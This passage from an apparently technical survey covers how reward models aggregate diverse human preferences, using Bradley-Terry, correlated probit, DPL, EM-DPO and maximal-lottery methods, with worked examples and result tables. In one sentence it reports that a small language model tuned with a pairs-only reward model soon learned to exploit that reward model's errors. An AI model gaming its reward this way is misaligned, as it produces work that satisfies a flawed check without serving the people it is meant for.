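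Other shapes do no better, which rules out the categorical version of DPL as well. Draw two independent utilities for dogs and two for cats, breaking any ties at random. Counting the possible orders shows that the two shares add up to

1/2 + 1/2 × P(both dog utilities are above both cat utilities, or both are below).

Either of these can happen only if the first and second dog utilities are both higher, or both lower, than the first and second cat utilities, respectively. The two comparisons are independent and equally likely to go either way, so they agree half the time. The shares therefore add up to at most 3/4 for any distributions, which means that independence prevents DPL from handling duplicates of both kinds.

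Treating the ratings of different items as independent can also make predictions for pairs wrong. Suppose half of the people rate both a and b high, half rate both low, and everybody likes b slightly more than a. Then b wins every comparison. A model that knows the two distributions exactly but treats them as independent predicts that b wins only 75% of the time, because in a quarter of its draws a is rated high and b is rated low.

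Training would change that prediction, because the model can fit the unanimous preference by moving the two distributions apart until they no longer overlap. The distributions would then no longer match how people rate the responses. DPL therefore learns the independent distributions that best reproduce the comparisons, and these match the spread of people's utilities only if those utilities are independent across responses. A narrow distribution may mean that people agree about a response, or that those who rate it highly also rate its competitors highly.

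This criticism doesn't apply to DPL's main purpose of detecting hidden context, because a model can show that a response is divisive without identifying which people like it.

### When the distributions become one ranking

To tune a language model, a developer has to turn each distribution into a single number, such as its mean. The Bradley-Terry model failed here in the example from the section on Borda count, where a beats b 60% of the time, a beats c 60% of the time and b beats c 90% of the time, but b gets the highest score. Independent normal distributions cannot fit these percentages exactly either. Doing so would require

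μ(a) − μ(b) = 0.25 × √(s(a)² + s(b)²),
μ(a) − μ(c) = 0.25 × √(s(a)² + s(c)²),
μ(b) − μ(c) = 1.28 × √(s(b)² + s(c)²).

Subtracting the first line from the second gives another expression for μ(b) − μ(c), which the triangle inequality limits:

μ(b) − μ(c) = 0.25 × ( √(s(a)² + s(c)²) − √(s(a)² + s(b)²) ) ≤ 0.25 × √(s(b)² + s(c)²).

The third line requires a difference about five times larger than this limit.

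The model can come very close, however. If the standard deviations of b and c are a hundredth of a's, suitable means give 60%, 60.7% and 90%. In that fit a has the highest mean, so the mean-and-variance version of DPL can put the majority's favourite first where the Bradley-Terry model puts b first. Learning such unequal standard deviations requires many comparisons of the same or similar responses.

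A distributional model with normal distributions cannot reproduce a majority cycle, because the option with the higher mean always wins more than half of the comparisons. Suppose 30% of people rank the options a, b, c, 40% rank them b, c, a, and 30% rank them c, a, b. Then a beats b by 60 to 40, b beats c by 70 to 30, and c beats a by 70 to 30. Two fits are equally good. One approaches 55% for b over a, 55% for c over a and 70% for b over c. The other also predicts that 55% prefer b to a, so both put b above a even though 60% of people prefer a to b.

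If everyone then moves c to the bottom of their ranking without changing how they rank a against b, the model can fit all three percentages arbitrarily closely, and it ranks a above b because 60% of people prefer a. The collective order of a and b has reversed only because opinions about c changed, which Arrow's IIA forbids. The same change reverses their order under Bradley-Terry and MixDPO. The mean-and-variance version of DPL therefore avoids some of these reversals but not all.

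The categorical version can fit the percentages 60, 60 and 90 exactly. Number its ten utility levels from 0 to 9. Put c at level 2, put b at level 3 with probability 0.9 and at level 1 otherwise, and put a at level 0 with probability 0.4 and at some level k above 3 otherwise. Any k from 4 to 9 produces the right percentages, and this causes a new problem:

| Upper level of a | Mean of a | Mean of b | Higher mean |
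|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.8 | b |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.8 | a |
| 9 | 5.4 | 2.8 | a |

All these fits reproduce every percentage and have the same loss, so the comparisons do not determine which of a and b has the higher mean. That depends on something else, such as the network's starting values or the small bonus that Siththaranjan and colleagues added for spreading probability over more categories. This is a concrete case of their impossibility result for average utility.

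Models that learn from ratings, such as QRM and DPRM, are less exposed to this problem. If people rate each response on its own, the average rating of a does not depend on whether c is in the dataset. But these averages rely on people using the rating scale in similar ways. The ratings also don't show which responses the same people like unless the data link each rating to a person.

### Averaging each person's scores

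If a developer fits a separate Bradley-Terry model for each person and averages the scores, the difference between the averages for a and b depends only on how people score those two, so opinions about c have no influence. This does not contradict Arrow's theorem, which applies to rules that use only rankings. Averaging also uses strength of preference, so the order of a and b can change even if everyone still ranks them the same way.

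Shirali and colleagues give a reason to prefer averages to other ways of combining people's scores. Adding 10 to all of one person's scores does not change the choices they predict, but it could change which option is picked by a rule that maximises the score of the worst-off person. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's scores always give a consistent order. Equal weights are the natural choice, but choosing the weights is still a policy decision. Liu and colleagues list average, subgroup and personal utilities as possible targets and do not choose between them.

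Learning the average requires knowing something about the annotators. Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility result for anonymous comparisons to any continuous model of how people choose, and then describe data that would be sufficient. Suppose one person of each type judges the same pair. Each person's odds are e to the power of their own score difference, and independent odds multiply, so

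P(all prefer a) / P(all prefer b) = e^(sum of everyone's score differences between a and b).

A reward model trained only on unanimous judgements can therefore learn the sum, which ranks responses in the same order as the average. Shirali and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF with three types of simulated user, who liked long, short and medium-length texts. Their reward model agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for a standard model trained on anonymous labels.

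The method uses only the pairs on which everyone agrees. If a dog lover and a cat lover, each with a score gap of 3, compare "dog" with "cat", they agree only 9% of the time, and when they do, one of them has chosen against their usual taste. The method therefore infers how strongly people feel from how often they make such exceptions.

An average of Bradley-Terry scores can favour one option even when most people prefer another, because the formula measures each person's preference relative to the noise in their own choices. Suppose two people each choose a over b 60% of the time and a third chooses b 95% of the time. Their score gaps (a minus b) are 0.41, 0.41 and −2.94, so b has the higher average even though two of the three lean towards a. The third person may care much more, but they may also just read more carefully or follow a simple rule, such as always picking the shorter response.

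An example by Shirali and colleagues shows how much this can matter. Two types of people, A and B, are equally common and score three responses as follows:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Average if type B answers half as consistently | 3.75 | 2.75 | 3 |

Response 2 has the highest average. If type B keeps the same tastes but becomes careless enough to halve its Bradley-Terry scores, response 2 drops to last place. Doubling everyone's noise would halve all the scores without changing the order of the averages, but Shirali and colleagues note that it would reverse DPO's ranking of responses 1 and 2. They also find that DPO's ranking of these two changes when response 3 rises from 2% to 4% of the pool, even though the scores stay the same.

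Poddar and colleagues found that VPL's scores had very different scales for different users, which made it harder to train one system to serve them all. To put users on the same scale, they replaced each score with the average probability that the user would prefer that response to the others in the data, which always lies between 0 and 1.

It is also that user's personal Borda count. Poddar and colleagues used these numbers to adapt behaviour to each user, which requires no collective ranking. But averaging them over all users gives exactly the population's Borda count, so the ranking would again depend on the pool. Dividing each person's scores by the gap between their best and worst response has a similar drawback, because adding a terrible response can widen that gap more for some people than for others. A common scale has to come from outside the comparisons, for example from ratings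 with a fixed meaning.

Shirali and colleagues also estimated how often the pool affects Borda rankings, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They divided respondents by political leaning, estimated each group's scores for the possible answers, and varied how often each answer appeared in comparisons. The ranking could change for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top answer for 136. For half of the 306, moving 23% of the probability from some answers to others was enough to change the ranking. These rates may not carry over to chatbots, because survey answers such as "very likely" to consider buying an electric car describe the respondent, and people do not choose between them as they would between two responses.

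The table compares the designs on the pet example and on Arrow's IIA. A model must violate Luce's IIA at the population level to get the pet example right, but MixDPO and DPL both violate it and still get the example wrong.

| Design | Luce's IIA for the population | Share of "dog" with "feline" added (should be 50%) | Arrow's IIA for the resulting ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Bradley-Terry score | holds | 33% | violated |
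| Bradley-Terry for each person, average score | violated, but holds for each person | 33% to 50%, higher if people answer consistently | outside Arrow's setting, because it uses strength of preference |
| Bradley-Terry for each person, average win probability | violated, but holds for each person | 33% to 50%, higher if people answer consistently | violated |
| MixDPO | violated if strength varies | 33% | violated |
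| DPL, mean and variance | violated in general | 25% to 50%, depending on widths that these pairs do not reveal | violated |
| DPL, categorical | violated in general | 25% to 50%, depending on shapes that these pairs do not reveal | ranking by means not determined by the comparisons |

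## 2025 and 2026: which data reveal how preferences are correlated

A reward model that allows for correlated preferences still has to learn the correlation from data. Suppose half of the people prefer "dog" to "cat", and half prefer "dog" to "feline". A person picks "dog" from all three messages only if they belong to both halves. "Dog" therefore gets half of the choices if the two halves are the same people, a quarter if the two preferences are independent, and none if the halves don't overlap. Anonymous comparisons of two messages show the size of each half but not the overlap, so they fit all three cases equally well.

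### What pairs leave open

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues study the correlated probit, in which the utilities of the options are jointly normal. They prove that pairwise choice probabilities do not determine the means and covariances of these utilities when there are three or more options. Adding the same random amount to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, never affects choices, so the researchers require the utilities to sum to zero and their variances to sum to n, the number of options. Even with these constraints, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances give the same pairwise probabilities (Theorem 3.2).

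The proof is short if all the means are equal. The difference between any two utilities is then normal with mean zero, so each option wins half of its comparisons whatever the correlations are. Even unlimited pairwise comparisons therefore contain no information about the correlations.

If the means differ, the share for a pair depends on the gap between the two means divided by the standard deviation of the difference in utility, so a larger gap can offset a larger standard deviation. Three options have two gaps and three standard deviations. Fixing the arbitrary scale removes one, which leaves four unknowns but only three percentages, one for each pair. With n options, there are n − 2 more unknowns than pairs.

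For example, suppose 60% of people prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c, and 69% prefer a to c. Thurstone's Case V, which assumes equal spreads and no correlation, fits these figures and predicts that 49% pick a from all three. A probit model with correlated utilities fits them just as well but predicts that 58% pick a. In this model, the utilities of b and c rise and fall together, so their difference varies less than half as much as the difference between a and b.

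Fitting a correlated probit to pairwise comparisons produces a covariance matrix even though the comparisons do not fully determine it. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) includes such a matrix in a model of pairwise votes on chatbots. It notes that many covariance matrices imply the same variances for the differences between chatbots, and it builds the matrix from a small number of factors. Theorem 3.2 shows that pairs do not fully determine the variances of the differences either. Using few factors reduces the number of unknowns, but part of the estimated correlation then comes from that restriction.

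### How a third option helps

Choices among three options supply the missing information. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues first convert them into rankings, using

P(i first, j second, k third) = P(j over k) − P(j is the best of three).

The right side is the share of people who prefer j to k but do not pick j from the three, so they must prefer i to both. In the pet example, people prefer "dog" to "feline" half the time and also pick "dog" half the time from all three. The probability of the ranking "cat", "dog", "feline" is therefore 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. Nobody ranks "dog" between the two words for a cat, as expected if "cat" and "feline" are duplicates.

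The rest of the proof is geometric. Since only differences between utilities matter, one can draw a person's three utilities as a point in a plane. Two of the options are tied along each of three lines, which cross at one point and cut the plane into six wedges, one for each ranking. A correlated probit corresponds to an oval cloud, and the probability of a ranking is the fraction of the cloud in its wedge. The share of people who prefer one option to another is the fraction of the cloud on one side of the line where those two options are tied.

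When the three utilities have equal means, the cloud is centred where the lines cross. Every line then cuts the cloud in half, whatever the cloud's shape, but the shape affects how much of it falls in each wedge. If the utilities are independent with equal variances, "dog" comes first in a third of the rankings, second in a third and last in a third. If "cat" and "feline" instead have a correlation of 0.9, "dog" comes first in 45% of the rankings, last in 45% and between them in 10%.

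We can recover the cloud's shape by stretching the plane until the cloud is round, which changes the angles between the lines. If the cloud is centred where the lines cross, each wedge then contains a fraction of the cloud equal to the wedge's angle divided by 360 degrees. The ranking probabilities therefore give the angles after stretching. From these angles we can work out how much stretching was needed, which determines the covariances.

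When the means differ, the cloud is off centre, and the pair percentages give the distance from its centre to each line. A 60% share, for example, means a distance of 0.25 standard deviations. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that, with these distances fixed, the probability of a suitably chosen wedge always rises with its angle, so only one angle can match the observed probability.

For more than three options, they solve each set of three separately and then join the results. Each solution has its own arbitrary scale, but the difference between two options' utilities must vary by the same amount in every set that contains both options. Matching these amounts puts all the solutions on a common scale.

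Calculating rankings from "best-of-three data" requires pair percentages as well as picks from three. With only three options, the picks alone are not enough because they give two independent numbers for the four unknowns. Combining pairs with picks also assumes that the third option doesn't change how people compare the other two. The asymmetric dominance effect, in which a decoy makes a similar product more attractive, would violate this assumption. Asking people to rank all three options avoids the need to combine the two kinds of data.

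### How many rankings are necessary

Identifiability assumes unlimited data. For finite data, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues give an algorithm that chooses which sets of three to show and receives a full ranking of each. To estimate every mean and covariance to within an error ε, it needs a number of rankings of order

n² / ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how rare the rarest ranking is. No method can do much better. If two options appear together too seldom, two different covariances for them produce nearly the same data, so each of the roughly n²/2 pairs must appear in about 1/ε² of the rankings. Doubling the number of options quadruples the requirement, and so does halving the error.

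If γ is the lowest probability of any ranking of three options, the proven bound on the number of rankings needed grows as 1/γ²⁴, so halving γ multiplies the bound by almost 17 million. Near-duplicates make γ small because hardly anyone ranks another option between them. For exact duplicates, γ is zero and the guarantee does not apply. The guarantee is therefore weakest where correlation matters most, though the algorithm may need far fewer rankings in practice.

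The theorem assumes a fixed list of options, but a language model can write any number of responses to any number of prompts. A reward model would therefore have to predict the correlation between two responses from their text, just as it now predicts scores.

### Simulated choices, sushi and films

In their main experiment, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues showed each model one person's ranking of four options and had it predict which of two others that person preferred. A logit model cannot use the ranking, because it gives everybody the same scores. A correlated probit can, because someone who liked "cat" will probably like "feline". These are the median accuracies on simulated data:

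| Means | Correlations | Logit | Probit from pairs | Probit from best-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | none | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Equal | plus or minus one | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Equal | random | 50% | 51% | 67% |
| Different | none | 70% | 66% | 70% |
| Different | plus or minus one | 79% | 95% | 95% |
| Different | random | 63% | 68% | 71% |

With equal means, the probit trained on pairs did no better than guessing, as the theorem implies. When the means differed, it learned a good deal, and in one case it matched the model trained on best-of-three choices. This is compatible with the theorem because ten options have 53 unknowns but only 45 pairs, so pairs with unequal means can rule out most covariances without identifying a unique one. When there was no correlation, the probit trained on pairs still estimated some, and it was less accurate than the logit.

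The results on real preferences are much less striking. The researchers used sushi rankings, joke ratings and two sets of film ratings, and turned the ratings into rankings. The table gives median accuracies for four of the 16 versions of these datasets:

| Dataset | Logit | Probit from pairs | Probit from best-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, everyone ranked every item | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |
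| MovieLens, films with over 10,000 ratings | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Netflix, films with over 100,000 ratings | 62% | 59% | 62% |

The probit trained on best-of-three choices had the same median as the logit in 14 of the 16 versions, was two points better in one, and was one point worse in the other. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues explain that differences in average popularity dominate these datasets. The probit trained on pairs was worse than the logit in all 16 versions, by one to five points. A developer who replaced a Bradley-Terry model with a correlated one but kept the same pairs could therefore lose accuracy.

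The learned correlations look sensible. On the Netflix data, the two volumes of *Kill Bill* have a correlation of 0.57, and *Memento* and *Pearl Harbor* have a correlation of −0.41. But even sequels are far from duplicates. If three films were equally popular and equally divisive, and two of them had a correlation of 0.57 but were uncorrelated with the third, the third would get about 39% of the choices. It would get 33% under plain logit and 50% if the other two were exact duplicates.

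Correlation made a clearer difference when the task was to choose a menu. The researchers used each model to pick the sushi menu that would maximise the average value customers get from their favourite item on it. For a menu of one, all the models chose fatty tuna. For a menu of two, the logit added ordinary tuna, the next most popular item, while the probit trained on best-of-three choices paired sea urchin with a kind of tuna. Sea urchin divides people, and those who like it tend to care less for tuna, so this menu has something for both groups. More people in the test set found their favourite sushi on it. The probit trained on pairs proposed eel and fatty tuna.

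Offering a second item adds little if the same people like both. Suppose two items have the same average utility and a standard deviation of 1. Offering both instead of one adds 0.56 to the average customer's utility if their tastes for the two are independent, 0.67 if the correlation is −0.4, and only 0.18 if it is 0.9. A logit model does not account for these correlations and always picks the items with the highest scores. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot that offers several drafts. For a single response, only the average utility matters, and the models agreed in that case.

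None of these datasets contains preferences between language model responses. The closest connection to language models is that some versions of the film experiments represented each film by a language model's embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a text. The experiments therefore don't show how strongly people's preferences among chatbot responses are correlated, or whether a large reward model could learn those correlations.

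### One choice from each annotator

Mixed logit has a similar problem with pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) studies a version in which each response has known features, such as relevance and style, and each annotator weighs them differently. If each annotator compares only one pair, even an unlimited number of annotators may not reveal how these weights are distributed in the population. For example, if half of the annotators have weights β and the other half have −β, every pair splits evenly, whatever β is.

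Under fairly mild conditions, a single pick from three options by each annotator is enough to reveal how preferences are correlated. The features must vary freely enough, extreme weights on them must be rare enough, and the responses annotators see must not depend on their tastes. Chidambaram and colleagues take this result from a 2012 paper by Fox and three other economists. The developer doesn't need to know who made which choice.

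To see why a third option helps, take three responses that one camp scores at g, 0 and −g, while an equally large camp scores them at −g, 0 and g. Every pair splits evenly for any g. But when all three are on offer, the middle response gets a share of

1 / (1 + e^g + e^−g).

The compromise response's share is 33% at g = 0, 24% at g = 1 and 5% at g = 3, so this share shows how far apart the camps are.

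This method assumes that the logit formula, and therefore Luce's IIA, holds for each individual. If each person treats some responses as duplicates, the estimated weights can be wrong. Identifiability also doesn't mean that a small sample is enough. In McFadden and Train's simulation of two opposed camps, 1,000 such choices were rarely enough to reveal the division.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea with simulated users and 990 short phrases about personality, such as "act wild and crazy". They created three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and let each user make one choice among two or three phrases. Their method, EM-DPO, alternates between estimating which type each user belongs to and training a separate language model for each type with DPO. They then measured how well the best of these language models predicted the choices of each type:

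| Training method | Type 1 | Type 2, opposite of type 1 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, one model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, one choice from two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, one choice from three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO with the true types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Using choices from three options improved results for the two opposed user types, but most of the gap to the models trained with known types remained. For the third type, ordinary DPO did better than both versions of EM-DPO. A choice from three options also contains more information than a choice from two, so part of the gain may come from having more information about each user.

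Pairwise comparisons can identify some mixtures. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, study a population with exactly two types, each of which follows its own Bradley-Terry model. They prove that anonymous pairwise comparisons almost always determine both sets of scores and the share of each type if there are at least five options. Five options give ten pairwise percentages to determine nine unknowns, while four options give only six percentages for seven unknowns. If people choose from sets of three instead of pairs, four options are enough.

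"Almost always" here means generic identifiability, which allows exceptions that together have zero volume. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) distinguishes this from strict identifiability, which holds for all parameter values. Two equal camps with opposite scores are one of the exceptions. Exact opposites are unlikely in practice, but camps that are nearly opposite produce percentages close to 50% on every pair, so a developer would need a great deal of data to tell them apart from people who answer at random. The theorem also applies only if the developer knows that there are two types. Many datasets contain only two responses to each prompt, so a reward model could use the result only by combining information across prompts.

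### Several answers from the same person

Pairwise comparisons reveal much more if the dataset records which answers came from the same person. Someone who prefers "dog" to both "cat" and "feline" belongs to the overlap described at the start of this section. The fraction of people in this overlap equals the share that "dog" would get among all three if people answer consistently, and approximates it if their answers are noisy. In the earlier mixed logit example, with a score gap of 3 between liked and disliked messages, 45.5% of people would choose "dog" in both comparisons and 46.7% would pick it from the three.

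Psychologists have long used such data. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) reviews experiments in which every person makes all the comparisons, which makes it unrealistic to treat one person's answers as independent. The review describes models based on Thurstone's full law that allow for correlation. Tsai and Böckenholt point out in *Two-level linear paired comparison models* that paired comparisons contain information about how individuals differ as well as about average preferences. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) shows more generally that if researchers can observe how the same people choose from every set of options, the joint distribution of these choices determines the distribution of preferences, whatever form those preferences take.

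The drawback is that each annotator has to answer many questions. Chidambaram and colleagues note that the number of sufficiently different comparisons needed to recover one person's weights from pairs grows with the number of features. A reward model may use thousands of features, so learning each annotator's weights separately is impractical. Learning the correlations in a population is easier, because many people can each contribute a few linked answers. The rankings for InstructGPT already contained such links, although its loss did not use them.

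Asking the same person the same question twice separates lasting disagreement from momentary noise, as noted earlier. To measure the lasting part, code each answer as 1 or −1, and let τ be the variance between people's average answers. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

P(two different people disagree) − P(one person disagrees with their earlier answer) = τ / 2.

In the example with a gap of 3, two people disagree about "dog" and "cat" half the time, while one person contradicts an earlier answer 9% of the time. So τ is 0.82, close to the maximum of 1. If everyone answered at random, both rates would be 50% and τ would be 0. Letting people skip a question also identifies the share who have no preference.

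Saravanan and colleagues simulated a developer who must decide whether to average out disagreement as noise, adapt to each user or ask for more information. Anonymous forced choices led to decisions little better than chance, even with 512 labels per pair. Adding only repeated questions or only the option to skip distinguished some of the cases that call for these three decisions, and adding both distinguished all of them. But finding out whether the people who like "cat" also like "feline" requires their answers about different pairs, because repeating the comparison of "dog" with "cat" does not show this.

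Shirali and colleagues consider having one person of every type label each pair. As explained in the previous section, unanimous labels then reveal the average utility. They also prove that, with more than three types of people who follow the Bradley-Terry model, any loss that trains the language model directly and still converges on the right answer must discard every pair on which the types disagree. A developer can keep those pairs by training a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards and using the average to relabel the data.

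### Two thresholds for each response

In distributional reward models with independent normal utilities, pairwise comparisons determine neither the common scale of the means and standard deviations, discussed earlier, nor a constant that could be added to every mean. Fang and colleagues determine both by also asking whether each response's utility exceeds a low threshold t₁ and whether it exceeds a higher threshold t₂. One can think of the answers as grading the response as bad, normal or good.

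Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that the response exceeds each threshold, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which the standard normal curve reaches those probabilities. The standard deviation s and the mean μ of the response are then

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂),
μ = t₁ + s × z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of judgements put a response above the low threshold while 50% put it above the high one. Then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1. If only 69% put it above the low threshold, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

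This gap is milder than the missing correlations. A shift or a common scale changes neither the order of the means nor any predicted choice, whether from two options or ten. The scale does affect tuning, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty for moving away from the reference model, but a developer can adjust that penalty directly. Missing correlations change the predicted choices from larger sets, and no single setting can correct this. The thresholds don't reveal the correlations, since they describe each response separately. The model of Fang and colleagues still treats utilities as independent, so it would fail the pet example in the same way as DPL.

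They trained reward models on four datasets with several judgements per pair. In MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 the judgements come from people, and in PersonalLLM from ten other reward models. The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks for models built on a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model, supplying the threshold labels:

| Training data and benchmark | Bradley-Terry | Normal distribution, pairs only | Normal distribution with thresholds |
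|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, RewardBench | 71.7% | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| MultiPref, PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| HelpSteer3, RewardBench | 79.4% | 78.7% | 83.8% |
| HelpSteer3, PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 61.4% |
| PersonalLLM, PPE-P | 59.2% | 59.5% | 60.8% |

Fang and colleagues also report gains on HelpSteer2. The model trained only on pairs produced strongly correlated means and standard deviations, so the standard deviation added little information beyond the mean. Adding threshold labels weakened this correlation. When the researchers tuned a small language model with the threshold-trained reward model, its scores from a larger reward model kept rising or held steady. When they used the reward model trained only on pairs, the language model soon learned to exploit that reward model's errors.

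Fixing the shift and scale cannot explain the gains in accuracy, because neither affects which of two responses scores higher. More likely, the labels added new information about quality. They came from a strong existing reward model or from language models that graded each response on six criteria. The reward model thus learned partly from another model's judgement, which might help a Bradley-Terry model too.

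The meaning of the widths also depends on the source of the labels. In a simulation, Fang and colleagues drew each threshold label from the response's true distribution of utilities, as their theory requires, and recovered both means and standard deviations. In the experiments with real responses, a single judge scored each response, and they set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of that judge's scores. These labels reflect one judge's grading, so only the split votes on pairs contain information about human disagreement. To measure that disagreement with thresholds, a developer would need several people to grade the same or similar responses.

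### Lists and the logit formula

Xu and colleagues found that reward models trained on choices from lists of three or four responses scored an unpopular response above a popular one. A model of correlated preferences also needs choices from such lists. These findings are compatible because the wrong ranking comes from fitting a softmax to the choices.

In their example, 60% of people preferred either of two interchangeable responses to a third, but those two got 30% of the picks each and the third got 40%. Three unrelated responses could produce the same split if the third really were the best. Picks among all three responses can't distinguish these cases, but comparing the third with one of the others can. Under Luce's rule, the third would win that comparison 57% of the time, but in the example it wins only 40% of the time.

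The third response beats either copy 40% of the time and wins 40% of the choices among three, so by the formula for rankings, the probability that someone ranks it between the copies is zero. A correlated probit can fit this pattern arbitrarily closely by raising the correlation between the copies towards 1, and it gives the copies a higher mean than the third response. A logit model has no parameter for the overlap between the people who like one copy and the people who like the other, so it can only fit the third response's 40% share of the three-way choices by giving it a higher score than either copy.

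Full rankings of three are the safest data to collect if a developer has not yet chosen a model. A correlated probit can learn from the whole ranking, and a Bradley-Terry model can learn from its three pairs without the reversal that occurs when it learns from picks from lists. Recording who gave each ranking takes almost no effort and lets the developer fit a mixed logit later.

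## 2023 to 2026: learning methods without a standard Bradley-Terry reward

With richer data, a reward model can learn which preferences go together, but the developer still has to combine many people's preferences into one policy. A Bradley-Terry fit combines them by Borda count. Since 2023, researchers have proposed replacing or repairing that rule. One proposal drops scores and learns only how often people prefer one response to another. Others keep one score per response but fit it differently.

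### A model of pairs

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) trains a network as a preference model. The network takes a prompt and two responses, y and y′, and outputs P(y over y′), the estimated share of people who prefer y. The only restriction is that P(y over y′) and P(y′ over y) add up to 1. The network can therefore output 60% for a over b, 70% for b over c and 70% for c over a, a cycle that no set of scores can fit.

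The network is trained as an ordinary classifier on the recorded choices. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the output for each pair is the true percentage for that pair, however often other responses appear in the data. A Bradley-Terry score does depend on how often they appear, because it reflects how a response does against the whole pool. With limited data, the network must generalise from some pairs to others, so the pool still affects its output to some extent.

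A preference model doesn't have to satisfy the product rule that Luce's IIA implies. But it only predicts choices between two responses, so it doesn't solve the duplicate problem either. It doesn't predict how many people would pick "dog" if "cat" and "feline" were both also options.

### A game between policies

In a majority cycle, every response loses to some other response, so there is no obvious best one. Munos and colleagues instead look for the best policy, meaning a language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses. Let P(π over π′) be the probability that a random person prefers a response from policy π to one from policy π′. The method, Nash learning from human feedback, aims for the policy that solves

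max over π of min over π′ of P(π over π′).

This is a zero-sum game. If both players use the solution, neither can do better by switching, so it is a Nash equilibrium. Any policy wins half the time against itself, so no rival policy beats the solution more than half the time.

For a fixed list of responses, the solution is a voting rule from the 1960s called the maximal lottery, as Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove. Let M(a, b) = P(a over b) − P(b over a) be the majority margin of a over b. The lottery's probabilities p come from a linear programme:

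maximise v, subject to
sum over a of p(a) × M(a, b) ≥ v for every option b,
with no p(a) below 0 and all of them adding up to 1.

The best v is always 0, because the two players have the same options. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that the programme can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the margin table.

For the cycle above, the margins are M(a, b) = 0.2, M(b, c) = 0.4 and M(c, a) = 0.4. The three constraints, with v = 0, are

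against a: 0.4 p(c) − 0.2 p(b) ≥ 0,
against b: 0.2 p(a) − 0.4 p(c) ≥ 0,
against c: 0.4 p(b) − 0.4 p(a) ≥ 0.

They hold at the same time only if p(a) = p(b) = 2p(c), so the lottery gives a and b 40% each and c 20%. Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

If one option beats every other by a majority, the lottery picks it with probability 1. In the population from the section on Borda count, a beats both b and c by 60 to 40, so the lottery always picks a, while the Bradley-Terry model ranks b first.

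Munos and colleagues give an example with three nearly equal groups whose preferences form a cycle. If one group shrinks slightly, the maximal lottery's probabilities also change slightly, whereas a policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry reward can switch entirely from one response to another. They consider the gradual change better aligned with diverse preferences. However, the lottery changes gradually only when preferences form a cycle. With two options, it also switches entirely when support passes 50%.

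### Red, blue and green

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the two approaches on a question about favourite colours, with these preferences:

| Colours on offer | Two people in five | Three people in five |
|---|---|---|
| Red, blue | red, blue | blue, red |
| Red, blue, green | red, green, blue | blue, red, green |

Adding green doesn't change anyone's preference between red and blue, but it reverses their order in a Bradley-Terry fit. Blue leads by 0.41 without green, and red leads by 0.31 with it. This happens because everyone prefers red to green, while only three in five prefer blue to green, which raises red's Borda count above blue's.

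The researchers drew 2,048 comparisons from each population and used them to tune copies of Gemma 2, a language model with two billion parameters. One copy went through standard RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the original model. The other used self-play preference optimization (SPO), which approximates the maximal lottery. They also tried three equal groups whose preferences form a cycle. The tuned models gave these answers:

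| Population | RLHF | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| Red and blue | almost always blue | almost always blue |
| Red, blue and green | almost always red | almost always blue |
| Majority cycle | almost always green | each colour about a third of the time |

In each round, SPO samples several answers from the current policy and rewards each with its average win rate against the others. This is again a kind of Borda count, but the pool consists of the policy's own answers. As the policy stops answering "green", green drops out of the pool, and blue then beats red by 60 to 40. RLHF keeps using scores from the original pool, in which green is as common as the other colours.

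The experiment confirms the theory's prediction for three possible answers. It doesn't test whether a network can learn such preferences from text, because SPO took the win rates from a table calculated from the dataset. The researchers also sampled a tenth of each batch uniformly from the colours, which helps the policy explore but would be difficult with open-ended responses.

### Which independence the lottery has

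Maura-Rivero and colleagues conclude that maximal lottery methods satisfy IIA. They distinguish Arrow's condition from Luce's, but their experiment illustrates a narrower property than Arrow's. Ties aside, removing an option that has zero probability in a maximal lottery doesn't change the lottery, because it already does at least as well as every rival and still does when there are fewer rivals. Green loses to both other colours, so it has zero probability.

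Removing a member of a cycle, however, can change the relative probabilities of the remaining options. In the lottery of 40%, 40% and 20%, removing c leaves a with a majority over b, so a rises to 100% and b falls to zero. Similarly, removing green from the paper's third population would raise blue from a third of the answers to all of them, because two of the three groups prefer blue to red.

The same happens when only the rankings change, as in Arrow's condition. If everyone moves c to the bottom, a beats both of the others and gets 100%. The probabilities of a and b go from equal to 100% and 0%, even though nobody has changed how they rank a against b.

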